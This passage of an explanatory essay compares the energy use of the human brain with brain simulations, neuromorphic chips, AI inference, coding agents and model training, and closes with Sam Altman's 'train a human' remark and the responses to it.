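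But regenerating the weights works only if they are random to begin with and never change. Once learning has altered a weight, its value depends on the synapse's history, which a random-number generator cannot reproduce. A simulation of a particular person's brain, or of any brain that keeps learning, would have to store its weights.

This is also why a network of 86 billion neurons on LineShine cannot read or plan. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions, but they drew the individual weights at random. The network therefore has roughly the size and large-scale wiring of a brain but none of what a person has learned, much like an AI model before training. The researchers use it to study how normal resting activity differs from epilepsy, and learned content may matter less for that purpose.

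Markus Diesmann, a co-author of the Leonardo study, still expects size to matter. Futurism quotes him as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. That is a good reason to build large simulations, but researchers would also have to find the weights that would make one intelligent.

### Where 2.7 billion watts comes from

The figure of 2.7 billion watts comes from *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, by Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan. They started from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that aimed to simulate an entire mouse brain in biological detail. One simulation of 10 million cortical neurons used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, and Stiefel and Coggan put the human brain at 1,000 times the mouse's total. Multiplying 270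 kilowatts by 10,000 gives 2.7 billion watts.

On these assumptions, the machine would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still need eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity. Simulating the brain in real time would take 28,800 times as much power, about 7.8 × 10^13 watts. That is about 65 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022, which Stiefel and Coggan put at 1.2 × 10^12 watts.

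They also correct for speed, but get a higher answer because of an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the 12 watts they allow for a brain gives a ratio of 2.25 × 10^8. They state it as 9 × 10^8 and carry that through the calculation, so their final figures are about four times what their inputs support. For example, they estimate that a machine three times as capable as one human brain would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, but their inputs give 2.3 × 10^14 watts.

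The claim has since spread without any mention that it includes a correction for speed. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The 2.7 gigawatts alone are about 0.2% of the country's generating capacity. The far larger claim depends on both the slowdown and the assumption that a machine has to reproduce Blue Brain's level of detail.

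### Copying a brain and matching one

That assumption matters far more than the factor of four. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes how Blue Brain's models divide each neuron into many compartments and fit the density of ion channels in them to recordings from real cells. Stiefel and Coggan's inputs imply that simulating one second of a human brain takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is between Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating the membrane's electrical activity and for simulating metabolic chemistry. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, nearly all of the simulation's computation goes into reproducing biology.

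This table compares the energy for one second of human brain activity under different assumptions. The second row uses the macaque model on V100 chips. The next two rows assume that a computer does 10^15 FLOP at its rated efficiency, which is optimistic because LineShine and Fugaku achieved only a small fraction of their peak performance.

| What the machine does | Energy for one second, in joules |
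|---|---|
| Blue Brain's level of detail, scaled to a human brain | 7.8 × 10^13 |
| Single-point neurons, scaled to 10^14 synapses | 6 × 10^8 |
| 10^15 FLOP on Blue Brain's computer | 1.8 × 10^5 |
| 10^15 FLOP on Frontier | 1.2 × 10^4 |
| A human brain | 12 to 20 |

The first and third rows describe the same computer but differ by a factor of about 400 million. The Frontier supercomputer would lower the third row's energy by a factor of 15.

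Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy a brain's structure, but argue that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and that networks of highly simplified neurons are not enough. Even if leaving out biological detail saved a factor of 1,000, they say, the energy problem would remain. They point out that Blue Brain's models omit glia, chemical signalling and much else, so a complete simulation would use even more energy.

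Stiefel and Coggan's reply assumes the point at issue. Simulating a neuron's ion channels makes a digital computer imitate a very different device, which can take a lot of energy. The same is true when a brain imitates a computer. If a person takes a minute to multiply two numbers by hand, their brain uses 1,200 joules at 20 watts, while Frontier uses about 10^-11 joules for one FLOP. By Stiefel and Coggan's method, computers would be a hundred trillion times more efficient than brains. Neither comparison measures how much energy the imitating machine would need to do the useful part of the job in its own way.

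Even researchers who simulate brains leave out detail they don't need to answer their question. For a model of the mouse visual cortex, the Allen Institute simulated about 52,000 neurons in detail and surrounded them with 179,000 simpler ones, each represented as a single point, which were there only to prevent unnatural behavior at the model's edge.

### How neuromorphic chips work

Neuromorphic chips build some features of neural tissue into their circuits instead of imitating them with arithmetic. When a GPU runs a layer of an ordinary neural network, it usually multiplies every input by every weight and adds up the results, even if many inputs are zero. In a spiking chip, each artificial neuron keeps a running total, similar to a biological neuron's voltage, in memory beside the circuit that updates it. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a short message to the neurons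 it connects to. Each receiving neuron looks up the connection's weight in its own memory and adds it to its total. A neuron that receives no messages needs little or no computation.

The energy savings depend on how few neurons are active. Suppose 2% of them fire in a given step, and sending a message and finding the right weight makes each addition use ten times as much energy as one on a GPU. The chip then uses a fifth of the GPU's energy. If 10% of the neurons fire, it uses as much energy as the GPU.

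Brain-like chips differ in which features of the brain they borrow. Chiel and colleagues describe Intel's Loihi 2 as a chip that communicates through spikes but completes all the processing for one time step before starting the next. Intel's Hala Point combines many Loihi 2 chips into one system. Machines from SpiNNcloud, the company behind SpiNNaker2, let many small processor cores exchange messages without keeping to a common time step, and connect neighbouring cores more densely than distant ones. IBM's NorthPole does ordinary low-precision arithmetic instead of using spikes, and borrows mainly the idea of keeping memory beside the processing.

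Cameras suit the event-driven approach. Riaz describes sensors modelled on the retina, whose pixels send data only when they detect a change in the scene. An ordinary camera records every pixel dozens of times a second, even if nothing moves. Event cameras use a fraction of the power and work in fast motion, glare and near-darkness. Operators have used them in space to track debris. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power.

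Neuromorphic chips are also well suited to simulating neurons. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model that follows the mapped wiring of a fruit fly's brain. *Constructive community race* (2025) presents a model of a small cortical circuit, with its full natural density of connections, as a shared test that has advanced neuromorphic computing. Comparisons are fairer when every group runs the same network, but this test still favours neuromorphic chips because it involves sparse spikes. A good result shows that a chip can simulate brain tissue efficiently, not that it can write software or answer questions.

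### Whether AI will need them

Chiel and colleagues argue that AI needs hardware of this kind because data centres are using more and more electricity and water. They say energy use rises steeply with size in a network where every neuron connects to every other, because doubling the neurons quadruples the connections. In a brain, each neuron connects to a limited number of others, so energy use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. If 86 billion neurons were all connected to each other, they would have 7 × 10^21 connections, at least seven million times as many as the human brain has.

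Large language models have only part of that problem, however, because their designers have already made them sparse by other means. Kimi K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one token and runs on conventional chips. A neuromorphic chip would have to outperform conventional chips running a sparse model like this, rather than a dense one of the same size.

Industry is already very quickly making multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), the basic arithmetic of neural networks, cheaper. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) argues that neuromorphic engineers should instead work on dense, cheap memory combined with processing, on chips that learn while in use, and on avoiding conversions between analogue and digital signals. The aim would be AI systems that work outside data centres.

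The argument about memory starts from how GPUs become efficient. A GPU saves energy by handling many users' requests at once, so that one transfer of the model's parameters from memory serves them all. This is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token with b requests in a batch as

E(b) ≈ (mb + k)/b = m + k/b,

where k is the energy spent moving the parameters and m is the extra energy each request needs. With one request, the user pays for the whole transfer. Large batches make the transfer almost free per token, but each user waits longer for the next one. A brain responds quickly without batching, and a chip that keeps its parameters beside the arithmetic can avoid much of k.

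A manufacturer's claim about a neuromorphic chip's efficiency therefore depends heavily on the batch size of the GPU it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a GPU uses 50 units of energy to move the parameters and 1 unit to handle each request. It then uses 51 units per token for a single request, but only 2 units per token for a batch of 50, because the whole batch shares the energy of moving the parameters. A neuromorphic chip that used 5 units per token would be about ten times as efficient as the GPU handling a single request, but would use two and a half times as much energy as the GPU handling the batch. Both comparisons could be accurate, but only the second would matter to a data centre with a queue of users, because it can batch their requests.

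Large models are also hard to fit on chips that keep memory beside processing. The fast memory that fits among a chip's circuits takes six transistors per bit, and its cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. According to Olin-Ammentorp, the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 50 megabytes of this memory in its main cache, alongside 80 gigabytes of denser, slower memory in the same package. If a brain-like chip had 50 megabytes for parameters and stored each in one byte, a model with 1 billion parameters would need 20 chips, and Kimi K3 would need 56,000. Even specialised machines that cover a whole wafer of silicon may need external memory for large models. In an event-driven machine, the chips that hold Kimi K3's idle parameters might draw little power, but they would still add to the machine's price.

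The clearest gains are on small or sparse workloads, where the parameters fit on the chip and most inputs can be ignored. Language models the size of Kimi K3 are close to the opposite. In September 2026, Riaz still described GPUs as the default choice for almost any AI task and expected neuromorphic computing to produce many specialised chips rather than one dominant design.

Capable AI does not require neuromorphic hardware, since today's language models run on conventional chips. Neuromorphic hardware could matter more for a robot or a drone, which gets all its energy from a battery. Such a machine also handles only one stream of input, so it cannot spread the energy used to move its parameters over thousands of users.

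## Energy per operation and energy per task

A human brain runs on 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100 draws hundreds. The chip may also do more work each second, so an efficiency comparison has to divide work by energy. Work can be measured in arithmetic operations or finished tasks. The brain's lead per operation depends almost entirely on the estimate of how much computing it does. Its lead per task depends on what counts as the same task and whose energy is included.

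### An exaflop on 20 watts

In *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST researcher Advait Madhavan makes the popular claim that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, on 20 watts. The Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts for the same speed, a million times as much energy per operation.

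A reader asked in the article's comments what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it. Madhavan replied that he had used published estimates collected in a report on brain emulation, which ranged from 10^15 to 10^18, and that the calculations were "back of the envelope". His figure of a million therefore comes from the top of that range, and the bottom would give a thousand. Carlsmith's best guess is also 10^15 FLOP/s, and Christiano's comparison of communication speeds suggested no more than 10^14.

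These amounts of computing are judged enough to match the brain, so dividing them by 20 watts, the brain's power use, gives the efficiency a computer would need to match the brain on the same power.

The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Frontier's exaflop counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, whereas Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are precise enough for a synapse. With mixed precision, which uses shorter numbers where they suffice, Frontier reached 9.95 × 10^18 operations a second, almost eight times its 64-bit speed, according to Innovations Report's *Super speeds for super AI*. The table uses an assumed power draw of 20 megawatts for Frontier in both cases. Its last column uses the 2026 accelerator that Sharma lists, which peaks at 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers.

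| FLOP/s credited to the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Brain's lead over Frontier, 64-bit | Brain's lead over Frontier, mixed precision | Brain's lead over the 2026 accelerator, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |

Switching from Frontier's 64-bit arithmetic to a recent AI chip's 4-bit arithmetic shrinks the efficiency gap 500-fold, and using the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power instead of the highest shrinks it another 10,000-fold. In the bottom row, the chip is five times as efficient as the brain. However, four bits may be too few if a program also has to reproduce the timing of signals, and longer numbers take more energy.

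### The brain against 170 accelerators

Olin-Ammentorp counts each spike through a synapse as one operation instead of choosing a FLOP/s figure. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations a second. At 20 watts, this is 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, which engineers usually write as 3.5 to 35 tera-operations per second per watt (TOPS/W).

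Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the comparison fall below even the lower figure. Some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers reach or exceed it, and Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to keep shrinking and perhaps disappear within a decade. Sharma's 2026 accelerator is nominally within the brain's range, at 25 trillion operations per joule. The neuromorphic system Hala Point is too, with 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule according to The Next Platform's *Sandia pushes the neuromorphic AI envelope with Hala Point supercomputer* (2024).

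Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that treating a synapse as a single multiplication leaves out a lot. If a computer needed 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain's score would rise to between 350 and 3,500 trillion per joule, far beyond any of these chips. An average firing rate of 0.1 spikes a second would divide the score by seven. The survey shows that chips have improved, but it can't show how close they are to the brain without a reliable estimate of how much computation each spike represents.

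Part of the improvement comes from using shorter, less precise numbers. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports that Nvidia's data-centre chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, and cites a trend of efficiency doubling every two years. That trend would give only about a 30-fold gain in ten years, so lower precision probably accounts for much of the rest. At its lowest precision, the recent B300 uses about a quarter of the energy per operation of the 2022 H100. A program gets the full benefit only if it works with numbers that short.

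### What a chip's rating leaves out

A peak rating assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how much energy a server uses in practice. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on two Nvidia Blackwell graphics chips and metered the graphics chips, the ordinary processors, the memory and the whole server.

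When the server batched requests arriving at 16 a second, it used 0.92 joules per output token. When it solved mathematics problems one at a time, it used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times as much. If the model uses all its parameters for each token, the two-FLOP rule gives 54 billion FLOP per token. The server therefore achieved about 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule with batching and 1.8 × 10^9 without, if we ignore the work of reading the prompts. A brain credited with 10^15 FLOP/s would be 850 times as efficient as the server with batching and 28,000 times as efficient as the server without it. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the factor of two in the table, because the server used 16-bit numbers and a different chip from Sharma's, but they show how far efficiency in real use can fall below a peak rating.

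Memory traffic explains much of the loss. When the model handled one request at a time, cutting the power limit from 600 to 400 watts per chip did not slow it, because the arithmetic units were mostly idle for lack of data. A limit of 300 watts cut the chips' speed to a third and raised the energy per token to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts.

The graphics chips also accounted for only 55–59% of the server's energy, and the rest went to the processors, fans, power supplies and other parts. When the model worked as a software agent, running commands and reading the results, the two graphics chips drew about 800 watts while it generated text and 150 watts while it waited for a command to finish. The processors stayed active throughout.

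A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in power conversion. Operators report this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Google's average is 1.09. Large services also keep spare machines running to handle traffic surges and breakdowns.

### Prompts and words

Companies have published few measurements of how much energy their AI services use. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. That much energy would run a human brain for 43 seconds.

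Google's median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which the AI chips took 0.14 Wh, their host computers 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and the building 0.02. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure leaves out training, outside networks and users' own devices, and Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that it doesn't cover images or video. Google reports that the median fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through better models.

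Two other published figures are similar. Sam Altman has said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, without explaining what that includes. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient data centres. It also finds that several well-known estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they were based on less efficient operation.

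To calculate Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind the assistant by their average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt, and report that model's average. The result is therefore not the middle value of individual prompts. They chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a reasonable guide to the energy used by an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use.

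Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, model AI electricity use at Australian universities. In their model, the 10% of requests that use the most energy account for about 60% of the electricity, averaging 13.5 times as much per request as the rest. One visible prompt can also set off several further calls to the model. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts therefore misses 70–93% of the modelled electricity, depending on the scenario. They estimate that a university with 20,000 students now uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year for AI, about as much as 100 human brains. The uncertainty range is 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours, and one scenario for 2030 reaches 287 megawatt-hours.

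Energy per prompt is hard to compare with human energy use because the answer may be a date or a report. Olin-Ammentorp instead compares energy per word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Assuming two tokens per word, twelve language models running on Nvidia chips used less than that. Measurements by Luo and colleagues agree only when the server is busy. On the same assumption, their model used about 1.8 joules per word when it processed problems in batches, but 60 joules when it processed them one at a time.

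Speech is the brain's fastest way of producing words. Someone who writes 500 words of finished prose in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. Similarly, a model may generate thousands of hidden tokens before a short answer. Slower writing and hidden tokens both raise the energy per word without changing the efficiency of a neuron or a chip, so whole tasks make a better comparison.

### Seven hours of work

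The human brain uses 140 Wh during seven hours of work, as much energy as 580 median Gemini prompts. Such work rarely consists of short, unconnected questions, so the closer equivalent is an agent, an AI system that plans, uses software tools and checks results over many steps.

Agents use more energy mainly because they reread their own work. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent contains 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247 tokens of output. The system has already processed about 63,000 of these context tokens in earlier steps and kept the results in memory, so only about 5,000 need full processing. A request in an ordinary conversation contains about 1,000 tokens.

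Luo and colleagues measured the energy an AI agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The agent used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh) per task, enough to run a brain for 41 hours. The server uses that much energy in about 35 minutes at its average power. Many of these faults would take a programmer far less than seven hours, so the agent used much more energy on them than a brain would have.

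However, the server ran only one agent at a time. At 58.4 joules per output token, 830 Wh corresponds to about 51,000 tokens per task. A busy server generating those tokens at 0.92 joules each would use only 13 Wh. Batched agents would use more than that, because they also have to process a growing context and run their tools, but the calculation shows that the energy per task depends on how many agents share the server.

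Most other figures for agents combine logged token counts with inferred energy use. Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these tokens were stored context that the model reread, and about 0.4% were output. Nobody outside the company knows how much energy a stored token takes, so he assumed 10% of the energy of a new one and also tried 1% and 25%. Together with two other published methods, these assumptions gave a range of 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours and a best estimate of 170.

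Hausfather's average prompt used about 150 Wh, slightly more than a brain uses in seven hours, and his median session used 600 Wh. Simon Couch's earlier *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) estimated 41 Wh for a median session. Hausfather's sessions were much longer, at around ten million tokens against 592,000 for Couch's, so the estimates come to about 60 Wh per million tokens for Hausfather and 69 Wh for Couch. This agreement is weak evidence that the energy per token is right, because both men inferred it from published estimates rather than measuring it.

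The number of tokens in a day's work is even less certain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a forum post, suggests that some current agents need between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens to do one person's work for a day. At 60 Wh per million tokens, 2 million would take 120 Wh and 20 million would take 1,200 Wh. An agent's energy use would then range from slightly less than the brain's to nearly nine times as much. This difference is far smaller than the millionfold gap in Madhavan's comparison, but the estimate depends on a rough token count, an inferred energy figure, and the assumption that the agent finishes the work.

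### Unequal work and failed attempts

An agent that fails has still used the energy, and someone has to check whether it succeeded. If each attempt has probability p of success, independently of earlier ones, the average energy per successful result is

E(success) = (E(attempt) + E(check)) / p.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt uses 100 Wh, half of attempts succeed, and a person needs an hour to check each attempt. The person's brain uses 20 Wh per check, so a successful result takes an average of (100 + 20) / 0.5, or 240 Wh.

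Some tasks are beyond a model no matter how often it tries. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small model on a consumer device, where it solved 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each failed run used about 3 Wh, and there were 4.3 failures for every success, so failures alone added about 13 Wh to each solved task. That is still less energy than the brain uses in an hour, but the tasks the model solved were probably the easier ones, so the figure can't be directly compared with the energy used by a person who can also solve the rest.

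Some energy studies measure very little successful work. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) criticises an earlier study of coding agents for testing only small models that solved almost none of their tasks. Model size is also a poor guide to energy use. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), two models with about 7 billion parameters differed 6.4-fold in average energy use across five programming tasks. That study recommends judging a model by the energy it needs to produce usable results.

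*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) compared people with a language model on the same 12 programming-contest tasks. The model got up to five queries per task, and on nine tasks it used all five and still needed human help. Work with the model produced 20 to 44 times the carbon emissions of manual work. Contest problems have tests that show whether a program works, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the sample is small, the tasks are short, and models have improved a lot since then. The ratio would also differ for a task that takes a person days.

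### Brain, body, food supply and data centre

The human energy figure in these comparisons can vary even more than the machine's, depending on what is counted. A demanding task often raises the brain's power use by less than 5% of its resting level, so seven hours of concentration may add under 7 Wh. The brain's total use in that time is 140 Wh. Because the brain needs the heart, lungs and liver to work, the whole body can also be counted. Olin-Ammentorp puts its power use at about 100 watts, or 700 Wh over the seven hours.

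Food also takes energy to produce. If farming, transport, refrigeration and cooking use ten joules for each joule a person eats, the food for those seven hours takes 7,000 Wh. An office adds a similar amount. *MADP* (2026), a study of AI systems that process invoices, assumes that each worker has 10 square metres of office, which uses 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. Spread over 220 working days, that is about 7,300 Wh a day.

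The table lists these boundaries beside those for the coding agent that Luo and colleagues metered. The two columns cover different amounts of work. The agent's last two rows apply Google's PUE and Garland and Heneghan's allowance of 1.31 for uneven demand, networks and spare capacity.

| A person working for seven hours | Wh | An agent attempting one software task | Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brain activity for the task | under 7 | Graphics chips only | 460 |
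| Whole brain | 140 | Whole server | 830 |
| Whole body | 700 | Server and building overhead | 900 |
| Food supply, at ten joules per joule eaten | 7,000 | Same, with networks and spare capacity | 1,190 |
| Office space alone | 7,300 | | |

The human figure is at least 1,000 times as high when it counts the food supply instead of only the task's extra brain activity, while the agent's is 2.6 times as high when it counts the whole service instead of only the chips. Comparing chips with a person's food supply can therefore make the machine look far better, and comparing a data centre with a brain's extra activity can do the same for the person. These figures exclude the energy used to train the machine and to raise and educate the person.

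In 2024, Bill Tomlinson and colleagues made an early comparison of AI and human emissions for writing and illustration that counted human emissions very broadly. They assigned the writer or artist a share of a country's average emissions per person for the time the work takes, and concluded that AI emits far less per page or picture. But that share includes emissions from heating, travel and food, which people use whether or not they are working. The comparison also treats a page by a person and a page by a model as the same product, though one may need much more correction than the other.

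*MADP* makes a similar choice when it counts the energy used by a worker's commute and office but allows only 0.5 Wh per AI query, plus another 50% for the data centre. This comparison could be right if the company closed the office and the worker stopped commuting. If the same people stay to check the invoices, they still use most of the energy counted on the human side.

What to include in the comparison depends on the question. An engineer asking whether better computing hardware is possible should compare the brain with a whole server, because both include memory and communication. Someone estimating how agents affect total energy use should count only the energy that changes. Hausfather's brain would have used 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day whether or not he handed tasks to agents, and the agents used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day on top of that.

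## What learning costs: a childhood and a training run

Comparisons of energy per answer or per task leave out the energy that the model and the adult brain used while learning. A brain running at 20 watts from birth to the age of 20 uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). Training a leading AI model can take tens of thousands of times as much energy, but the trained model can serve a billion people, far more than one adult could.

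### Twenty years at 20 watts

Few developers publish the energy they use for training, so most figures are outside estimates. One of the most detailed is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the training run used H100 chips for a total of 246 million hours. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, which Epoch multiplies by 2.03 to include the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips rarely draw their maximum. Over 246 million hours, this comes to 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310,000 MWh.

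The number of chip-hours is the weakest part of this calculation, because Epoch had to infer it from xAI's often vague public statements. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the same run, about half of Epoch's 154,000. The energy figure could easily be wrong by a factor of about two as well.

Earlier models took much less energy to train. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 MWh, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. That is nearly 300 times what a brain uses in 20 years, but only about a three-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. According to the French developer Mistral's own figures, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months emitted the equivalent of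 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is less than a seventh of Epoch's figure for Grok 4's training alone. Emissions are a poor measure of energy use, though, because they also depend on how the electricity was generated.

Estimates of the energy a person uses to learn depend on what one counts. Olin-Ammentorp uses the whole body's 100 watts, because the body gathers the signals a person learns from. A small child uses less, so this figure is somewhat too high. The broadest measure in the table is total US energy use per person, which is 81 MWh a year based on Epoch's inputs.

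| What is counted over 20 years | MWh | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 20 watts | 3.5 | 89,000 |
| Whole body, at 100 watts | 17.5 | 18,000 |
| Food supply, at ten joules per joule eaten | 175 | 1,800 |
| An average American's share of national energy use | 1,620 | 190 |

The last row understates the multiple, because the American total includes the fuel that power stations burn, while Grok 4's 310 GWh is only the electricity they deliver. Counting fuel in both totals would at least double the multiple.

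All the multiples also leave out experiments and abandoned models. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in Epoch's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at three AI companies. If the same was true at xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh. Ostrovsky adds that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so newer models have probably used more.

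### A childhood's worth of computation

The computing in a childhood can be estimated by multiplying the computing power needed to match the brain by the number of seconds a person takes to grow up. This estimate is called the lifetime anchor. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used it as one of six guesses at training compute in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Epoch AI describes her version as running from birth to age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the anchor is 10^24 FLOP.

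The total usually given for Grok 4's training is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the anchor. The training used 246 million chip-hours, or 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have done at most 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP at that precision. They would have reached the usual total at a little over half their peak speed. Ostrovsky's round figure for recent leading models, 10^26 FLOP, is 100 times the anchor.

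These multiples depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If it is 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the anchor is 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training run used only five times as much. If it is 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, the anchor is 10^30 FLOP, and no training run has come near it.

If 10^15 is about right, a childhood's worth of computation, used the way developers train models today, is not enough to produce an adult's full range of abilities. Grok 4 could write programs and answer difficult exam questions, but it could not do everything a 32-year-old can. Cotra had not expected a childhood's worth to be enough. She adjusted her lifetime anchor because engineered devices often compare badly with their natural counterparts, which gave a median of about 10^28 FLOP, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. Grok 4 used a twentieth of that.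 She gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

Training with 10^24 FLOP might still be enough. People learn in one childhood, so if 10^15 FLOP/s can reproduce what a brain does, including how it learns, some program could do the same with 10^24 FLOP, given a newborn's starting point and a child's experience. Nobody has written such a program. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much computation, but that doesn't show that computation is no longer the obstacle. The missing abilities might need even more computation, a different kind of data, or a body to practise with. Part of the extra computation also went into training on far more text than any person could read.

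The anchor also helps explain the difference in energy. Over 10^9 seconds, a brain uses 2 × 10^10 joules, and Grok 4's training used about 56,000 times that. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, this gap is the product of two factors: the training run did 500 times as much computation and used about 110 times as much energy per FLOP. With a lower figure for the brain, more of the gap comes from the amount of computation and less from the hardware, so at 10^14 FLOP/s the factors would be 5,000 and 11.

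The energy needed to train much smaller models is closer to the human figure. Olin-Ammentorp equates 25 years of human life, about 22 MWh at 100 watts, with training a model of 10 billion parameters. Whether this is right depends on how many tokens the model is trained on. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out how to correct the parameters. At Grok 4's energy efficiency, 22 MWh would train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 17 times the energy.

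### "A lot of energy to train a human"

Sam Altman made the best-known version of this comparison on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, at an event held by *The Indian Express* alongside the India AI Impact Summit. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that his interviewer, Anant Goenka, had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times.

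Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that Altman accepted AI's electricity use as a fair subject and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, mentioning 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a grown person each use to answer one question, and said that by this measure AI had "probably" caught up already.

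So Altman's preferred comparison leaves out training for both humans and AI. Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, interprets the dispute as being about which unit of comparison is legitimate. By Altman's measure, his claim is plausible for short questions. His figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query would run a brain for about a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer. But he published that figure in June 2025, before GPT-5, and it is of little use for estimating the energy used by agents that work for hours.

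Some critics objected to the comparison. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want technology equated with human beings. Wong (2026) argued in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* that "training a human" means living a life, including the failures and aimless wandering that generative AI exists to cut out. Neither objection changes the arithmetic, but Wong's points to a problem with what is counted. A child would eat whether or not AI existed, so an estimate of what AI adds to the world's energy use should include all the energy used in the training run and none of the energy used in childhood.

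Another criticism is the lack of published evidence. Antena 3's *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman care ne arată cum gândesc miliardarii*, a Romanian report on a Futurism editorial, repeats the editorial's question: if AI is as efficient as Altman says, why don't OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon publish its energy bills?

### Evolution as earlier training

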